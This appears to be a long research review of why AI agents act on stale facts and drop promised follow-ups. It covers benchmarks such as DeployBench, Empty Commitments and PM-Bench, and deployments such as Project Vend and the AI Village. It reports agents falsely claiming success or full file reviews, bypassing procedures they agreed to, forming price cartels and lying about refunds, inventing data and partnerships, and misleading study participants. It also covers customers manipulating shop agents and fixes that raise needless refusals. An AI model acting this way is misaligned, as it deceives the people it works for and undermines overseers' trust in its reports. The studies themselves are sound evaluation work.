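Planning help was the most dependable, and its benefit hardly varied with model size. State help mattered most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it has explored, and did little in GridWorld. Larger models tended to gain more from state help. Averaged over the puzzles, deleting the history helped the two smaller models and harmed the two larger ones. It was the most useful change in ListWorld but was harmful in GridWorld.

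These results make weak planning and poor tracking plausible causes of failure, but they don't cover every kind of unchecked state. State help in LUMINA gives the agent only information it could have worked out from its own history, and nothing in the puzzles changes unless the agent changes it. For the paper agent, such help could include the "6 boxes" it read at step 3, but not the fact that a colleague has since taken four. The models are also small and old, although a shorter test on ListWorld with Gemma 3 and GPT-4o gave broadly similar results.

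Epoch AI found that the effect of history length also varied by model among much stronger agents. It let the history grow to either 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or about 90% of the model's maximum before condensing it. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, equivalent to almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The other three models' scores differed by less than five points between the two limits.

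Lost context is therefore a cause for some agents, but keeping the full history does not solve the problem for all agents. The history contains the stock level, along with thousands of lines that no longer matter. Notes have a similar problem. An outside audit of the Earthborne Rangers test by Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

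### Running a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much longer job, running a football club for 20 simulated years. The simulation pauses about 19 times a season, and each pause starts a new conversation. The harness supplies a summary of the club's league position, cash, wages, injuries, warnings and pending offers, and the agent's notebook and last ten actions. To see anything else, such as a player's contract or the transfer market, the agent has to use one of 12 query tools, with up to 30 queries per pause.

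The limit probably didn't restrict agents much. The median run had about 1,760 model turns over 374 pauses, or fewer than five per pause, though one turn can contain several calls. Wang and colleagues don't report how often agents used each query tool, so their results give only indirect evidence of what the agents looked up.

The best such evidence is the timing of agents' contract renewals for players. Expiry dates are known years ahead, and the squad list shows them. Claude Fable 5, which scored highest, typically opened talks 18 months before a contract ran out and left 4% of them to the last six months. Claude Opus 4.8 typically opened them ten months ahead and left 20% to the last six months. Across 15 models, those that renewed earlier tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.45. With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten.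 A late renewal also doesn't prove that an agent failed to check the expiry date, since the agent may have decided to wait, and the game pauses anyway when a contract is running down.

Agents can't check some of the state in FM-Bench because no tool returns it, so a rule to check before acting is little help. Players' true abilities are hidden, and so is the lowest price a seller will accept, which rises after each rejected bid. The median model made 30 offers for every player it signed, while a script that could read the hidden prices needed only one. In one run, a model raised its wage offer from 12 million to 18 million a year in response to a player's demands, because it had no good estimate of what he was worth.

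Agents mostly kept track of the facts that the harness did supply. Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models in one league and had a judge model read the models' notebooks from the first seven years. The judge found no invented players or finances. The summaries may explain this, but there was no run without them for comparison.

### When an agent assumes it has finished

An agent's assumption that it has succeeded is easier to study when the task has a definite end. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set agents 51 such tasks. In each, the agent received a research paper, its code and an almost empty computer, and had to get the software working. After the agent stopped, a hidden program tested the installation by running a short version of one of the paper's experiments. Five models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks.

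Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent chose to stop, not because it ran out of time or steps. Only 60 of those 102 agents claimed success in the report each had to write, while 32 claimed partial success and ten claimed neither. Wang and colleagues count both kinds of claim as a mismatch with the verdict, but agents that claimed partial success had usually failed. Of the 33 that stopped and made this claim, 32 had failed.

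The 60 false claims make up a third of all failures, and they make a claim of success a poor guide to whether the software works. Only 74 runs passed, and one of those reported partial success, so passing runs made at most 73 claims of success. Among runs that passed or stopped themselves, at least 45% of claims of success were therefore false (60 of at most 133). This figure was calculated here from the published counts. It applies to a test with deliberately difficult tasks and two weak models, which account for 70 of the 102 early stops.

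In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent had tried out the real software before stopping, and only 16 relied on superficial checks such as opening a help page. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It tested one component on a toy model and reported success when the test passed. The paper's own experiment then crashed because a required package was missing.

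This is like an agent confirming that a supplier's website is working and concluding that its order went through. The query succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the order was placed. The instructions may be partly to blame, since they asked for "a simple test" without revealing the experiment that would decide the result, so an agent could follow them closely and still fail.

### Alerts, schedules and checks before acting

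An alert is the most direct remedy for a fact that has changed since the agent checked it. In the paper example, the stockroom system could add a notice to the agent's next prompt when somebody takes boxes. LUMINA comes closest to a controlled test of supplying state this way, and its results are encouraging for TreeWorld but not for GridWorld. Its summaries were always correct and never reported an outside change, so real alerts could help more or less than these summaries did.

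Epoch AI made the opposite change when it revised its board-game test in July 2026. Agents' prompts had previously included the contents of the discard piles, but now agents had to request them. Comparing scores from before and after the revision would not isolate the effect of this change, because Epoch AI also changed the scoring method and other settings.

Agents don't always act on the facts they are given. FM-Bench's shared league showed Claude Opus 4.8 its cash balance at every pause. In year 10 the agent noted that it should spend idle cash on better players, but it finished with about 2,100 million unspent.

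Scheduled checks don't depend on the agent noticing that it needs one. How well they work depends on how fast the facts change. If changes come at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, and the agent checks every $d$ days, its information is out of date for this share of the time:

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda d}}{\lambda d}$$

If a price changes every 50 days on average, an agent that checks it weekly will have an outdated price about 7% of the time, and one that checks monthly about 25%. For a single order, checking just before buying is better. Regular checks are more useful for slow developments, such as a rival's cultural victory, that nothing the agent does would prompt it to check.

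FM-Bench has 13 scheduled pauses a season, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the game without them. An enforced monitoring schedule for CivBench has only been proposed. The gains from LongHorizon-Harness are some evidence for regular checks in general, but its audits were one of several changes made together, so we don't know how much they contributed.

The harness can require, rather than just recommend, a check before an irreversible step. It could reject an order for paper unless the agent had queried the price in the last hour. Better still, the order could state the price the agent expects to pay, and the supplier's system could refuse it if the price had changed. This would leave no gap between the check and the action. Databases use a similar method to stop one user from overwriting another's changes. None of the experiments described here compares agents with and without such a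 rule.

An agent that assumes its action succeeded could likewise read the order back before reporting that it is placed. DeployBench proposes that agents work out a realistic final test from the paper and its code, but does not try this. Requiring agents to run a test before stopping would probably have achieved little, because 86 of the 102 had already run a substantial one.

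## What becomes of actions an agent says it will take later?

Suppose the agent in the paper order gets everything right on Monday and ends by promising to confirm delivery next Tuesday. Keeping that promise requires someone or something able to act on Tuesday, and a trigger, such as a timer or a notice from the courier, to prompt them. Whoever acts needs a record of the promise, because Monday's conversation may no longer be in the agent's context. Somebody also has to check afterwards that the confirmation happened, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the job was finished or forgotten.

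An agent's promise to handle a delivery on Tuesday can fail in three ways. It may be impossible to keep from the start, because nothing will run the agent on Tuesday. It may be possible to keep, but the agent never sets a reminder. Or the agent may set the reminder and still drop the job, for example by answering another message on Tuesday and forgetting the delivery. CivBench's RAG@K measures only whether an agent carried out its plans, so it doesn't distinguish between these failures.

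### Promises that nothing can keep

An empty commitment, as Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define it in *Empty Commitments*, is a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They write a commitment as

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

where $x$ owes $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the time window $\delta$, unless $\rho$ releases $x$ from it. In the paper order, the agent owes the firm a delivery check once Tuesday comes, by the end of that day. The commitment is empty if no sequence of steps open to the agent would lead to the check.

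Whether an agent's promise is empty depends only on its tools and on whether its software lets it act after its reply, schedule later actions, remember earlier conversations, and give tasks to other people. A tester can therefore judge a promise as soon as the agent makes it. Promises that depend on the user's next message ("once you send the file, I'll review it") don't count as empty, because that message will start the agent again.

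Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons an agent may be unable to keep a promise. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, such as sending an email it promised. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent won't be running, and the agent can't schedule it. In an agentive failure, another person must act ("a colleague will call you back") and the agent has no way to pass the job on.

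If the agent does have a suitable tool, the promise is feasible. It is "anchored" if the agent makes the necessary call before handing control back to the user, and "unanchored" otherwise. The test checks only for the right kind of call, so a reminder set for the wrong day would count as anchored. Tang and colleagues also look for false claims of completed action, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set none. Their failure rate is the share of replies with an empty commitment, an unanchored one or a false claim.

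### 293 requests in five setups

The test has 293 requests for later action: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering a fact for the next conversation. The models answered every request in five tool setups, both as a general assistant and as a support agent for a utility company. In half of the runs, the prompt also stated what the agent could do after its reply. The main test used four small open-weight models (ones anyone can download), each with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

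The table gives their average failure rates as a general assistant, with nothing stated about what happens after the reply.

| Tools | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets for a human team | 23.7% |

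When the models had no tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% a false claim. The rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. In another 41.2% of replies, the models said they couldn't do the task or explained how users could do it themselves.

Each added tool removed mainly the kind of failure it was meant to fix. A scheduler nearly eliminated temporal failures, but the models kept promising to remember things or send emails. With a scheduler, they failed on 3% of reminder requests but 62% of memory requests (averaged over both roles), so the 14.8% figure is a poor measure of how well they handle reminders.

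When it had no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies and told users about its limits in 81.6%.

### How reliable the checker is

These figures come from an automatic checker. A model first extracts every promise from a reply, and it is not given the list of tools the agent had. Fixed rules then determine whether each promise was feasible and anchored. The model also answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether the agent declines the request, and a program combines all these results into one label.

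Two people labelled 300 replies from the small models, including 100 that both of them labelled. They agreed very closely with each other (kappa 0.94) and less closely with the checker (0.70). The checker found 92% of the failures they found, but they confirmed only 69% of the failures it flagged. Its false alarms were typically honest refusals or clarifying questions that it mistook for empty promises.

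After allowing for these false alarms, Tang and colleagues estimate that the true rate behind the 45.9% figure is at least 31.5%. They appear to have multiplied 45.9% by the checker's precision across all setups, which could differ from its precision with no tools.

The 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol is less certain because the checker also used GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model graded its own replies, none of which have human labels. It also ran at a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and with some reasoning enabled. The gap is probably real, since even 31.5% is seven times as high, but its exact size is unknown.

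### Why having a tool is not enough

When the small models had a scheduler, they failed to call it for 16.4% of the promises that needed it. More than half of these failures came in replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. Excluding those replies, the rate was 7.6%. It was 8.6% for promises that needed the memory tool and 2.3% for those that needed a ticket.

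Tang and colleagues conclude that every model still promises some later actions without making the tool call that would enable them, but the evidence is thin for two of the five. GPT-6.1 Sol omitted that call for 1.2% of its scheduler promises, with an interval that includes zero. Gemma 4 12B omitted it for none. As a general assistant, Gemma made a few promises without the call, all involving memory or tickets, but those figures still include clarifying questions.

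The experiment doesn't isolate a cause, but the design of the agent loop may be one. A promise and a tool call are separate outputs, and nothing forces the model to produce both. If an agent writes "I'll remind you at 9" before setting the reminder, that message ends the loop before the agent can set it.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that a gap between what a model writes and what it does is inevitable if training rewards the writing without observing the actions. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow a procedure all ten times and bypassed it each time. Removing tools for delegating work raised compliance from 0% to 75%, so compliance also depends on the available shortcuts. The argument doesn't cover training in which a program checks whether the reminder exists.

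GPT-6.1 Sol avoided unanchored promises partly by making fewer promises. When it had a scheduler, it backed 34.8% of its replies with a tool call, compared with 54.8% for the small models, and it often asked a question first. Each test ended after one reply, so we don't know whether it would have set a reminder once the user answered.

### Three fixes and their costs

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the small models. The simplest adds a few facts to the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user writes. The next adds instructions, including one never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any reply the checker flags.

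A fix can also make a model refuse requests it could have served. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The setup without tools has no refusal column because the models couldn't serve any of the requests there.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
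| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts lowered failures by 6 to 13 points in the setups with basic tools, memory or tickets, but made no difference with a scheduler. Telling a model that it can't act between messages gives it a reason to decline but no reason to call the scheduler. The instructions named the scheduling tools, yet the share of unanchored promises hardly changed, and needless refusals more than doubled from 6.9%.

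Rewriting the flagged replies looks best in the table, but it can't add a tool call. A user who asked for a reminder gets a more honest reply but still no reminder, although the agent could have set one. The checker that flags the replies also grades the rewritten ones, so some of the improvement may come from wording that passes the check. A guard that sent the model back to make the missing call would help the user more, but Tang and colleagues didn't test one.

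### How often people ask for later action

The sources of the requests limit how well the 45.9% measures frequency. Tang and colleagues wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates and took 114 from commands to voice assistants and 26 from customer support. They also searched two large collections of chatbot conversations, but kept no requests from either after review.

Models also handled the hand-written requests worst. With no tools, the small models failed on 51.7% of them, averaged over both roles, compared with 26.2% of the voice commands and 12.0% of the support requests. The templates supplied all the requests for later delivery and nearly all the memory requests, which are the most likely to prompt promises. The 45.9% is therefore a rate per request for later action, in a mix the researchers chose.

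In about 49,000 chatbot replies from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People confirmed only seven of the 49 they examined, which lowers the estimate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Many of the others were lines in stories or emails that the user had asked for. The chatbots had no tools, and users may not have asked them for reminders they couldn't set.

### Claims that the work is done

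An agent's own report is a poor way to check whether it did what it said it would do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems. They compared each agent's report with its log of tool calls. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file, and all the files together fitted in every model's context window.

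Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap, even though they had been told to report the scope of their review.

Models differed in how they misled the user. When Claude Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it falsely claimed to have finished in 59% of runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but said nothing about the gap in 66% of its incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

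GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims of completed action in 5,860 replies to the requests for later action, according to its own grading. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, falsely claimed to have completed a file review in 34 of 100 runs. The newer model may be more honest, but its task was also easier to report on accurately. Setting a reminder takes one tool call, whereas a file review takes many, and an agent can easily lose track of what it has skipped.

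### Intentions that get lost

Even when an agent has properly set up an action it promised, someone still has to act at the right moment. Psychologists call remembering to do so prospective memory, and two benchmarks from 2026 test it in language models.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) takes an agent through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent picks an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. A task might be to take medicine at 21:00 or book an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear in the text, while others are in one of eleven channels that the agent has to query, such as the clock or the email inbox. The agent selects tasks from a menu that also contains decoys.

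The score is again F1, here computed from missed tasks and from premature or mistaken actions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of due tasks the agent did, $FP$ is the number of actions it took that weren't due, and $FN$ is the number of due tasks it missed. If ten tasks are due and the agent does six of them, plus two that aren't due, it scores 67%.

Eight models averaged 60.0% without help, 62.8% with a running to-do list, and 65.1% when they could switch on a "heartbeat", a regular prompt to consider checking the channels. The abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but the results tables give that agent 79.1%.

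The heartbeat's lead comes largely from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the heartbeat averages 64.1% and the to-do list 65.0%. Each model ran once per setup on the same week, so neither method is clearly better. Automatic heartbeats every 30 minutes raised the number of actions that weren't due from 199 to 489 across the eight models.

Tasks that carried over to a later day were harder. The models did 50.0% of them on time in the best setup and 44.6% without help. The week contained only seven such tasks, or 56 chances across the eight models, so the difference is three more tasks done on time. Agents did even worse on tasks whose cue appeared in a channel other than the clock, succeeding less than 17% of the time in every single-agent setup. Much of the apparent forgetting is therefore a failure to check the current state.

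PM-Bench is easier than the paper order in one respect, because it runs the agent at every step and shows it the pending tasks. With the paper order, neither happens on Tuesday unless somebody has arranged it. But a reminder could also make the real job easier. If it starts the agent at the right time with an instruction to confirm that day's delivery, the agent doesn't have to notice a cue.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model can recall a fact and whether it acts on that fact when the moment comes. In one example, a cello is in the trunk of a car, and many messages later the user says that they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello. When asked directly for such facts, GPT-4o got at least 98% right in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its success at bringing them up unprompted fell from over 90% in the shortest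 conversations to under 40% in the longest.

When the user explicitly asked for a warning, GPT-4.1's success on tasks like the one with the cello rose from 57% to 100% in short conversations and from 32% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. The explicit request makes the test closer to a real commitment, since the model has promised nothing in the ordinary version. But even with this request, success at 40,000 tokens was only 41% when the message that should have triggered the warning also asked for something else.

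Models that remind people more reliably may also give unnecessary reminders. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, gave 98% of the necessary reminders in short conversations without a competing request. When the user had already dealt with the problem, it stayed silent only 44% of the time. An office agent with this habit would keep following up on deliveries that had already arrived.

Other work can keep a model from following an instruction even within a single answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had a problem to solve. The drop was largest for instructions about how to end the answer.

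### Commitments in a story

"Commitment" has a different meaning in NCP-Bench, the benchmark from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A model narrates an interactive story based on a film while another model, playing a character, tries to disrupt the plot. The narrator's commitments are conditions that must stay true, events that must happen in a certain order, and goals that the story must reach. The narrator must also respect established facts, so if it has said that a door is locked, no character should walk through it later.

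The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in 42% of stories. If the risk of a contradiction were the same on every turn, it would be about 4% per turn. Conflicts with established facts ended 40% to 68% of stories, depending on the model.

These figures provide little evidence about promises to users. The narrator runs on every turn, so it needs no reminder of its commitments, and they can't be empty in Tang and colleagues' sense. Plot goals are the closest to delayed intentions, and only isolated runs reached all of them within 100 turns. But an opponent was trying to derail the story, whereas a firm's clerk generally wants the agent to succeed.

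### When each assumes that another has the job

When an agent shares a job with a person or another agent, each may leave it to the other. For example, an agent writes that the delivery check will happen on Tuesday, meaning that the clerk should do it, but the clerk assumes the agent will and takes it off her list. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) names it as a cause of the bystander effect, in which several people see something bad happening and each leaves it to the others to step in.

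Coding agents that work on separate copies of a project can also fail to make changes they promised. In an example from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent reports that it has added a setting at particular lines, but its partner can't verify this because it can't see that copy. The two copies can then merge without any error even though the promised change is missing. *AECP* (2026) calls this a commitment failure, in which one agent doesn't make a promised change and the other assumes it is in place. It would probably fall under misunderstandings between agents in MAST, the classification for multi-agent systems.

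*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) examined 22,500 interactions for a related weakness, in which models give up their own reasoning to agree with other agents. This is only indirect evidence about dropped tasks, because adopting another agent's answer isn't the same as leaving a task to that agent.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) discusses giving a single agent authority over the outcome, but results from PM-Bench suggest that this isn't enough. In one setup, three specialist agents watched for cues and updates, and a coordinator made every final decision. The team made 1,661 queries, compared with 106 for the agents working alone, but the coordinator failed to turn the specialists' information into the right action. The average score fell from 60.0% to 45.2%, and success on tasks that carried over to another day fell from 44.6% to 10.7%.

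When an agent relies on a person to do the promised work, it has to hand the job over explicitly. When the small models in the *Empty Commitments* test acted as support agents with no tools, 27% of their promises were for action by somebody else, compared with 1% when they acted as general assistants. A ticketing tool made such promises feasible under the test's assumption that the human team acts on every ticket. In a real office, nobody is responsible for a ticket until someone accepts it.

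Agreements can also lapse when one of the parties changes. *Relic* (2026) points out that if two agents agree to rerun the tests before merging their work, an agent that later replaces one of them doesn't automatically inherit the agreement. The same is true of a new session of the same agent, unless a record carries the agreement over.

### Keeping the record outside the conversation

Several recent systems therefore store promises separately from the conversation. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) keeps each intention as a structured record. Ordinary code tracks its status, and the language model handles only narrow questions of interpretation. With this system, small models beat the published PM-Bench results of larger ones. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates noticing a cue from deciding whether to act, which should reduce false alarms. It reports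 better results than existing memory systems and few unnecessary interventions. In both cases the designers tested their own system.

*AECP* applies the same idea to teams by checking each agent's code against its recorded commitments. Such a check needs evidence from a source other than the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares three records of a session: the agent's stated plan, its final report, and the log of its tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software writes the log.

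For the paper order, the record could hold the order number, the date of the check, who will do it, and a field for the result of the delivery query. The software would mark the job as done only when that query appears in the log with an answer from the supplier. If the field is still empty on Wednesday morning, the software could alert the clerk.

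## What is known about failures of agents in real use?

A firm that kept such a record for every order could count how often its agent failed to follow up. The evidence on real use discussed here comes from shops that agents ran for real customers, a nine-month public experiment, surveys of companies, and press reports. It shows that agents place orders on unchecked facts and fail to follow up outside tests too, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

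### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, has given them much the same job in a simulation and in real offices. Its founders described the simulation in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order products by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy at the agent's prices. Goods arrive a few days after an order, and the agent gets an email when they are in storage.

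Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average net worth of $2,218. A person who tried the job once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's net worth grew in only three of its five runs, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 23% to 88% (a 95% interval calculated here).

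Sonnet's shortest run began to go wrong when the agent assumed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, and told its helper to stock products that weren't there. It could have caught this mistake with a single call to a tool that listed what was in storage. It also misremembered the rules, believing that the game would end after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to contact the FBI.

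Backlund and Petersson report that every model had runs that derailed because the model misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck on something irrelevant. They found no clear link between these failures and when the agent's context filled up. The agents could keep notes, but Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never retrieved them.

### The same job with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic employees could message the agent to request products or haggle over prices. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler.

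Andon Labs then placed more machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The table compares failures in the simulation with failures in these first real shops.

| Failure | In the simulation | In the real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on unchecked facts | Treats undelivered goods as delivered | Sets prices without looking up costs, misstates the status of orders |
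| Dropping plans | Forgets orders, stops restocking | Announces an end to discount codes, then offers them again within days |
| Inventing facts | Emails a support team that doesn't exist | Invents a payment account, colleagues and a safety inspection report |
| Escalating | Declares the business closed and tries to contact the FBI | Describes a delay in refunds as a "nuclear" crisis |
| Giving in to pressure | Has no customers who can argue | Hands out discounts, free goods and nearly worthless credit deals |
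| Believing impostors | Has no customers who can pose as staff | Agrees to sell laptops for $5 each to people posing as an Andon Labs employee |

The first four kinds of failure appeared in both settings, which is some evidence that the simulation reflects real use. Andon Labs attributes false order statuses partly to lost context and partly to agents failing to use a tool to check what they tell customers. Other experiments had already suggested both causes, and here they affected customers waiting for their orders.

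Agents in the real shops also made promises they could not keep. On April 1, the shop's agent said it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Tang and colleagues would call this an empty commitment caused by a missing capability. On another occasion, an agent running the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b invented the safety report listed in the table and said it had emailed a copy, although it had already noted in its reasoning that it had no way to send the email.

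The failures in the last two rows depend on customers who can talk to the agent. In one case, a customer persuaded an agent to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then to let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. A simulated customer that responds only to prices can't do this, no matter how many times testers run the simulation.

But these customers worked at technology companies and enjoyed trying to fool the agent. Andon Labs reports that they tried several times a day at every site on most days. A clerk reordering paper has no reason to trick the agent, so even a careful count of these failures would probably overstate how often they would happen in an ordinary office.

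The report gives the number of users and the value of sales, but not the number of orders, promises or statements about deliveries, which one would need to calculate a failure rate.

### Newer models and stricter procedures

By December 2025, in the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shops were doing much better. They had expanded to New York and London and rarely had a week with a loss. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 in this phase. It could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, track its customers and set itself reminders.

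Anthropic says that requiring the agent to follow set procedures was among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. This provides some evidence from real use that requiring a check works better than leaving it to the agent.

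The model, tools and prompts also changed between the phases, with no clean break, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The size of each effect is unknown.

One of the reported improvements also looks smaller once refunds and store credits are counted. After Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times that number. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive.

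The agents were required to check price and delivery, but they accepted other claims without checking them. They believed an employee who said, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Two agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shop's agent also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. None of the shop's tools would have flagged these problems.

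According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs has since made its simulation more like the shops by adding suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Newer models failed in a different way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and less often. In a later competition between models, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

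The agents in the real shops refunded customers too much, while some newer agents in the simulation refunded too little. The models differ, and agents in the competition were told to make more money than their rivals, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the setting. A firm that had seen only one of these results could have guarded against the wrong mistake.

### Code that passed the tests

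Software allows a more direct check on test scores, because a project's maintainers can say whether they would accept an agent's work. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, which a program normally grades by running the project's tests.

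METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench. The figure allows for some inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. If this rejection rate applied evenly, an agent that scored 60% would produce an acceptable change on about 30% of tasks.

The 50% covers only changes that had passed the tests, so it is not the agents' overall failure rate. It also covers only first drafts. Human programmers normally get comments on a rejected change and try again, but the agents couldn't, and METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what they can do. With feedback, more of the changes would presumably be accepted, but the maintainers would have to spend more time on them.

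This is the best evidence on how far an automatic pass falls short of a professional's standard. It is less useful for studying the two failures of interest, because a rejection doesn't show whether the agent acted on an unchecked fact. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Open-ended goals in the AI Village

The AI Village gave agents much vaguer jobs. Between April and December 2025, its organisers set 19 models 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a newsletter, and each goal took 20 to 80 hours. Each agent had a computer, internet access and a Google workspace, and all of them shared a group chat (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*).

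The unchecked claim that wasted the most time was that a list of 93 contacts for an event existed. There was no such list, but OpenAI's o3 treated it as real, as did the other agents, and every agent lost more than eight hours. Tekofsky explains that o3 often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find the real data, then later treated the placeholders as real. This is worse than the outdated note in the paper order, because the agent relied on a fact that was never true and that it had invented itself.

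In another case, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote an online game and a website for people in poverty. Most of the emails contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the rest went to addresses that don't exist. This is one of the few figures from open-ended use with both a numerator and a denominator, but it covers attempted emails, and the share with invented claims could be different among those that arrived. The emails also came from a small group of agents that shared a chat, so one agent's invention could appear in many emails.

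The agents also dropped work they had been given. o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks at a time and worked on spreadsheets. Some early agents planned events and experiments that they meant to attend in person. During one experiment with human participants, the organisers stepped in to stop agents from misleading people about payment and ethical approval. If an agent offers a payment that nobody has agreed to make, the participant is left with a promise that no one is responsible for keeping.

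Agents improved a lot within the year. Those from late 2025 generally made fewer things up and stayed on task longer, and GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of abandoning goals and inventing resources. But each model had only one continuing copy with one set of memories, so an early accident could have shaped the behavior it became known for. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded several interface errors in its memory and then attributed its own wrong clicks to faulty software. A fresh copy might not have done the same.

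Tekofsky calls the events "existence proofs", and the term fits the successes too. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park, with some human help. Neither result shows how often agents would succeed again.

### Agents that companies have deployed

Companies usually give agents far less freedom than those in the shops or the AI Village have. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They focused on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Not everyone answered every question, so the denominators vary.

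| Finding | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 41 of 60 systems |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 23 of 31 systems |
| The system mainly serves people, not other software | 92.5% | 62 of 67 systems |
| The agent follows a workflow that people have laid out | 80% | 16 of 20 teams |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 teams |

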